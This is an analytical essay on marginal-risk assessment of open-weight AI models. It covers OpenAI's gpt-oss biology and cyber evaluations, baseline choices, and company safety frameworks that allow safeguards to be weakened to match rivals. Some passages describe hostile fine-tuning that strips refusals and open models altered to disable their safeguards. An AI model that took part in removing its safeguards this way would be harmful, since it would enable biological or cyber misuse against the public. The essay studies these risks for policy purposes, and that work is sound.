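Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, worse on the others, and about level with it on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It was generally more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. In the SecureBio tests it led DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could already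 do in biology with open-weight models, and this helped it decide to go ahead.

The two comparisons are biased in opposite directions. The researchers admit that OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the test underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 understates the addition because it used a version without refusals, which the public could not access. The researchers treated that version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public service, but a real attacker might have got much less. The test therefore gives better evidence on whether gpt-oss added to the risk from earlier open-weight models than on whether open release added to the risk from closed ones.

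Wallace's group also tested gpt-oss without comparing volunteers who used it with volunteers who had only the internet. Hong's trial shows that test scores can be a poor guide to success in the laboratory. The company that made gpt-oss was also evaluating its own product. The study compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of mid-2025, and each new release raises that baseline, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

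OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. Discouragingly, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, other researchers have used filtering to greatly reduce some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and the outcome seems to depend on how developers do it. Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

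### Finding flaws in software

That overlap is central to the automated search for software flaws, where Kapoor's group judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low. They considered attackers ranging from lone hackers to states.

Attackers already had good tools. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, had existed for many years, and some attack software was free. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reported no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws. It noted that such tools were advertised on the dark web, but that it was unclear what models, if any, they used.

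They also doubted that closed models were much safer for this purpose. A programmer who asks a chatbot to check code for flaws may want to fix the code or break into it, and the question looks the same either way. To illustrate this, they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, and both pointed out the same kind of error. One example proves little about how the models compare in general, but it shows why a closed developer's monitoring can miss misuse.

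"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" cited two examples of language models helping defenders: research that used them to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzer, and Google's use of them to explain what malicious files do. Defenders can also run such tools on their own systems at a scale that outsiders can't match. The paper's finding of low risk depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

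In August 2025, the evidence still suggested that the risk was low. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss remained behind o3 in cybersecurity even after hostile fine-tuning, and the company judged o3 to be well below its threshold for high risk. The tests used hacking puzzles and small simulated networks, which are easier than a real company's systems, so failure was more informative than success would have been. But the finding is already dated, because the best models of late 2026 are far better at attacking networks. The assumption that better models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders now needs fresh evidence.

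Some of the evidence missing in 2024 has since emerged. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, along with thousands of text models altered to disable their safeguards. These findings don't show that attackers succeed more often with such models. James Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. One reason is that an attacker can use a tool that often fails, while a hospital or power company cannot rely on one to run its defences.

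### How long a head start do defenders have?

Whether defenders have better tools now depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the lag at six months to a year in 2025. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated four to seven months. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the lag hasn't necessarily shrunk. It also varies by task. When the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was released in December 2025, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, according to James Zhang.

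The lag between closed and open-weight models helps defenders only if they get the stronger model first and act on what it finds. Closed developers have begun to arrange this. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities and did not release it to the general public. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in widely used software in January, and most users have installed the patch by September. An open-weight model that can find the same flaw would give attackers three months to exploit unpatched machines if it appeared in June, but most machines would already be safe if it appeared a year after the closed model.

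Restricting a model in this way also increases the marginal risk of releasing an open-weight equivalent. In 2024, attackers could ask ChatGPT about faulty code as easily as they could ask Llama 2. If they can't use a restricted model at all, they gain much more from an open-weight model that matches it. The 2024 finding of low marginal risk depended partly on closed models being easy to misuse, so it does not apply to an open-weight model whose closed equivalent is restricted.

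Defenders would also gain from an equivalent open-weight model. They could use it to check private code on their own machines, or when a closed service refuses their requests. Such refusals will become more common as developers tighten their filters, because legitimate security work resembles an attack. There is little direct evidence for these gains. The examples in the 2024 paper show language models helping defenders, but not that the defenders needed published weights. The argument is strongest for people outside the restricted programmes, such as volunteers who maintain a small piece of software that thousands of companies use, because an open-weight model may be the best tool they can get.

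## What should a new model's risk be compared with?

Kapoor and colleagues left the choice of baseline to the analyst, who may compare an open-weight model with older technology, a closed model or a hypothetical alternative. The choice matters more now than it did in early 2024 because so many capable models exist. A release that looks harmless compared with last month's models can look dangerous compared with a world without AI. No single baseline suits every decision. A company deciding on one release has good reason to consider what people can already download, but somebody also has to track how far the total risk has risen. A government that can make rules for every developer has less reason to treat their behaviour as fixed.

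### With or without the models that already exist

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) separates pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, from post-AI baselines, which include the existing models that most increase risk. "Pre-AI" is a loose label, since the paper's example is a world with only the technology of 2023, when millions of people already used ChatGPT. The important difference is that a pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline changes whenever someone releases a riskier model.

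To see why this matters, suppose the yearly risk of a certain disaster is 1% without AI, and five successive models each add half a percentage point.

| Release | Total yearly risk | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
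| Fourth | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Fifth | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

If no release may add more than one point, all five models pass against a post-AI baseline, but the third fails against a pre-AI baseline. Chen and Alaga fear the first outcome, in which each model looks safe compared with the one before it while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They also found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

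Percentage increases can hide the problem further. The first model raises the risk by 50% and the fifth by only about 17%, although both add half a percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rule that let each model raise the current risk by half would allow the risk to grow from 1% to about 7.6% after five releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth and calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

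Both baselines give the same total if somebody adds up the steps, since five half points make 2.5. But different companies release the models, and nobody has to keep a running total. The example also assumes that every model adds risk. If the fifth duplicated the fourth, withholding it would prevent nothing, yet a pre-AI baseline would still attribute two points of risk to it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, applies the cumulative argument to open-weight models. Small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial one, even if each looks acceptable. The report adds that the difficulty of estimating how a model changes the risk after release makes the problem worse. If developers tested each new model only against its predecessor, in trials as small as OpenAI's with GPT-4, the total risk could increase greatly even if no trial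 found a significant difference.

A fixed historical baseline has a different weakness. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, a comparison with 2023 will wrongly attribute some of the resulting danger to AI. Today's world without AI would be a better baseline, but nobody can observe it.

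Analysts can only estimate a pre-AI baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an attack as a scenario with several parameters. Analysts first estimate each parameter for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice. They then estimate the parameters again with the models available and calculate the difference in risk. This works less well for loss of control. A world without AI has no AI systems to lose control of, so the marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline is the whole risk.

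### How governments and companies took up the idea

In July 2024 the NTIA published the report that President Biden's order had required. The agency considered the marginal risks and benefits of open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor the risks rather than immediately restrict the models.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI starts from acceptable levels of risk. Signatories undertake to define clear and measurable thresholds and to explain how these guide their decisions (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025). The code also appears to let a company compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect its weights from theft, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025). This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a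 model if anyone can download a similar one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards against misuse.

Their brief, which GovAI published in October 2025, is mainly about safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published one, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in theirs, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

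Some of these reference points were much weaker than others. Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond existing tools and public research, which might or might not include rival models. Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models in its comparison. Meta applied its "critical" rating only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models would be rated "critical", because either could cause the catastrophe without the other.

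OpenAI's more detailed framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weak security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework a lower score for how it defines tolerable risk, partly because it let the company justify a release by comparing its risk with competitors'.

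Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, kept other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

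According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used to promise to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it no longer does. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and commits to those recommendations only where it can be confident that relevant competitors are following them too. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

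According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. It also pledged to match competitors' safeguards where these work better and cost about the same. The policy still uses a fixed baseline for one threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model could replace the rare experts a team would need if only the best AI models of 2023 existed. The company has also promised regular reports on the overall level of risk, so critics who find the marginal comparisons too lenient will be able to debate the total risk.

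### Matching a weaker rival

Williams and colleagues call using marginal risk sensible in general, but they object to a company weakening its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had defended this option, arguing that strict safeguards achieve little once such a model is available.

For this to be true, the company has to be right about the rival's abilities and safeguards, which is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had passed the threshold for extra protection. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to underrate those safeguards.

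Even a company with perfect information could increase the risk of misuse. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which weaker safeguards would leave that risk unchanged.

- **Awareness.** Attackers know about the rival's riskier model. A terrorist who doesn't may try a better-known chatbot and fail only because its safeguards hold.
- **Low switching costs.** Attackers can easily move to the riskier model. Williams and colleagues think this is usually so, but an open-weight model may take computing power and technical skill to run.
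- **No complementarities.** Two poorly protected models are no more useful together than one. They consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

The second condition is directly relevant to open weights. A closed model's safeguards keep some of their value after an equally capable open-weight model appears, because some attackers can't run the open-weight model themselves. The safeguards lose more of their value if a website offers that model ready to use.

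All three conditions concern deliberate misuse. Accidents depend more on how many people use a model. If a second company weakens its protections against harmful health advice, its users are newly exposed, regardless of what the first company has done. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster through loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could then erode. In a race to the bottom, the least responsible company sets the baseline, and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the slower "boiling frog" effect, many companies make small reductions that seem justified one by one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow a race but not necessarily end it, because a company can keep lowering its standards while staying slightly above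 the weakest developer. Open-weight releases also lower the baseline for good, whereas a closed developer can restore its safeguards after an outcry.

Comparison with other companies can also raise standards, if the baseline is the best existing practice rather than the worst. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths. Anthropic's pledge to match better safeguards resembles this transport principle.

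### Does other people's recklessness excuse one's own?

The AI researcher David Krueger, who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, rejects the marginal-risk approach. He imagines a biology laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk would not become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless. People rarely accept such an excuse from someone who endangers lives. Krueger thinks developers should coordinate to avoid building systems with unacceptable risks.

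Krueger also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, and that if the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much.

A reader responded with a hypothetical case in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 99.2%, or about 89.3%. With two developers, it would be 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total risk.

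Krueger accepted that the simple division was too naive, but it works better when the risks are small. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add almost one percentage point, bringing the total risk to just under 3%.

The reader's example refutes Krueger's arithmetic but strengthens the moral objection. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that the disaster would be almost as likely without it. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points of the total of 89, so most of the risk isn't attributed to any developer. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

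*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies compare a new model's risk with that of the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. This could happen before any of them has released a model.

For a regulator, unlike a company, the useful comparison is between a world with the rule and one without it. "Someone else will do it anyway" is a weak argument against a rule that binds everyone else too. The argument is somewhat stronger when important developers are in countries the rule doesn't reach, particularly if they publish weights that anyone can download.

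### Why not measure the total risk instead?

Absolute risk is hard to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and that there is little evidence for estimating their likelihood. A trial can still show whether people do a task better with a model than without one, even if nobody knows the yearly chance of a biological attack. Nuclear engineers often have records of how often components fail, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates for advanced AI rely more on qualitative judgement. A strict limit on total risk could therefore depend on an estimate that nobody can check.

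According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries use the severity and likelihood of harm, before and after safeguards, to judge whether a system meets criteria fixed in advance. AI companies can't yet do this with much precision. But even if they measure marginal risk, they still need to estimate total risk, because doubling a risk of one in a billion matters much less than doubling a risk of one in a hundred.

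The post-AI baseline also has a practical defence. If attackers can already download an equally useful model, withholding a second one may protect nobody while denying its benefits to hospitals and researchers. The argument is strongest for models that nearly duplicate existing ones, and OpenAI's own assessment put gpt-oss close to that in biology. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Its members would bear that disadvantage, so they have an interest in the argument, but it may still be correct.

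### Which objections reach the 2024 paper?

Kapoor and colleagues asked whether open-weight models add enough risk to justify restricting them. They did not suggest that a company should weaken its safeguards when a competitor does. Williams and colleagues' criticism of that practice and Krueger's complaint about using other developers as an excuse therefore largely don't apply to the 2024 paper.

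The cumulative objection applies when an open-weight model is compared with a closed one, because that baseline already includes the risk from AI. If closed models become dangerous and remain easy to misuse, an equivalent open-weight model will seem to add little risk, however high the total is. The paper's step on existing risk should reveal some of that total, but its procedure has no rule for acting on it. In the paper's defence, if closed models are just as dangerous, that is a reason to restrict both kinds, not only the open ones.

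### Combining a comparison with fixed limits

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tries to use both approaches. Its publishers, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight model developer Z.AI, advise developers to compare a planned release with existing tools and closed models, and to base the amount of checking on how they compare. A model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model at the same level needs standard evaluations, and one well below it needs only light checks.

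The framework also has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks. A developer whose model crosses one should suspend the release. Under the framework, an open-weight model crosses a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can supervise the downloaded copies. Developers are also expected to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

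If the amount of checking is tied to the best closed models, then as those models improve, an open-weight model with today's leading abilities will eventually count as well below the frontier and qualify for light checks, although it could still do the same harm. Lighter checks are reasonable if defences have improved by then. The framework's thresholds take account of this through society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. But the framework relies on an overall judgement, not a measurement, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

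It also recommends ways to gain time for those defences. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. The model was then offered more widely through an online service, and its full weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete.
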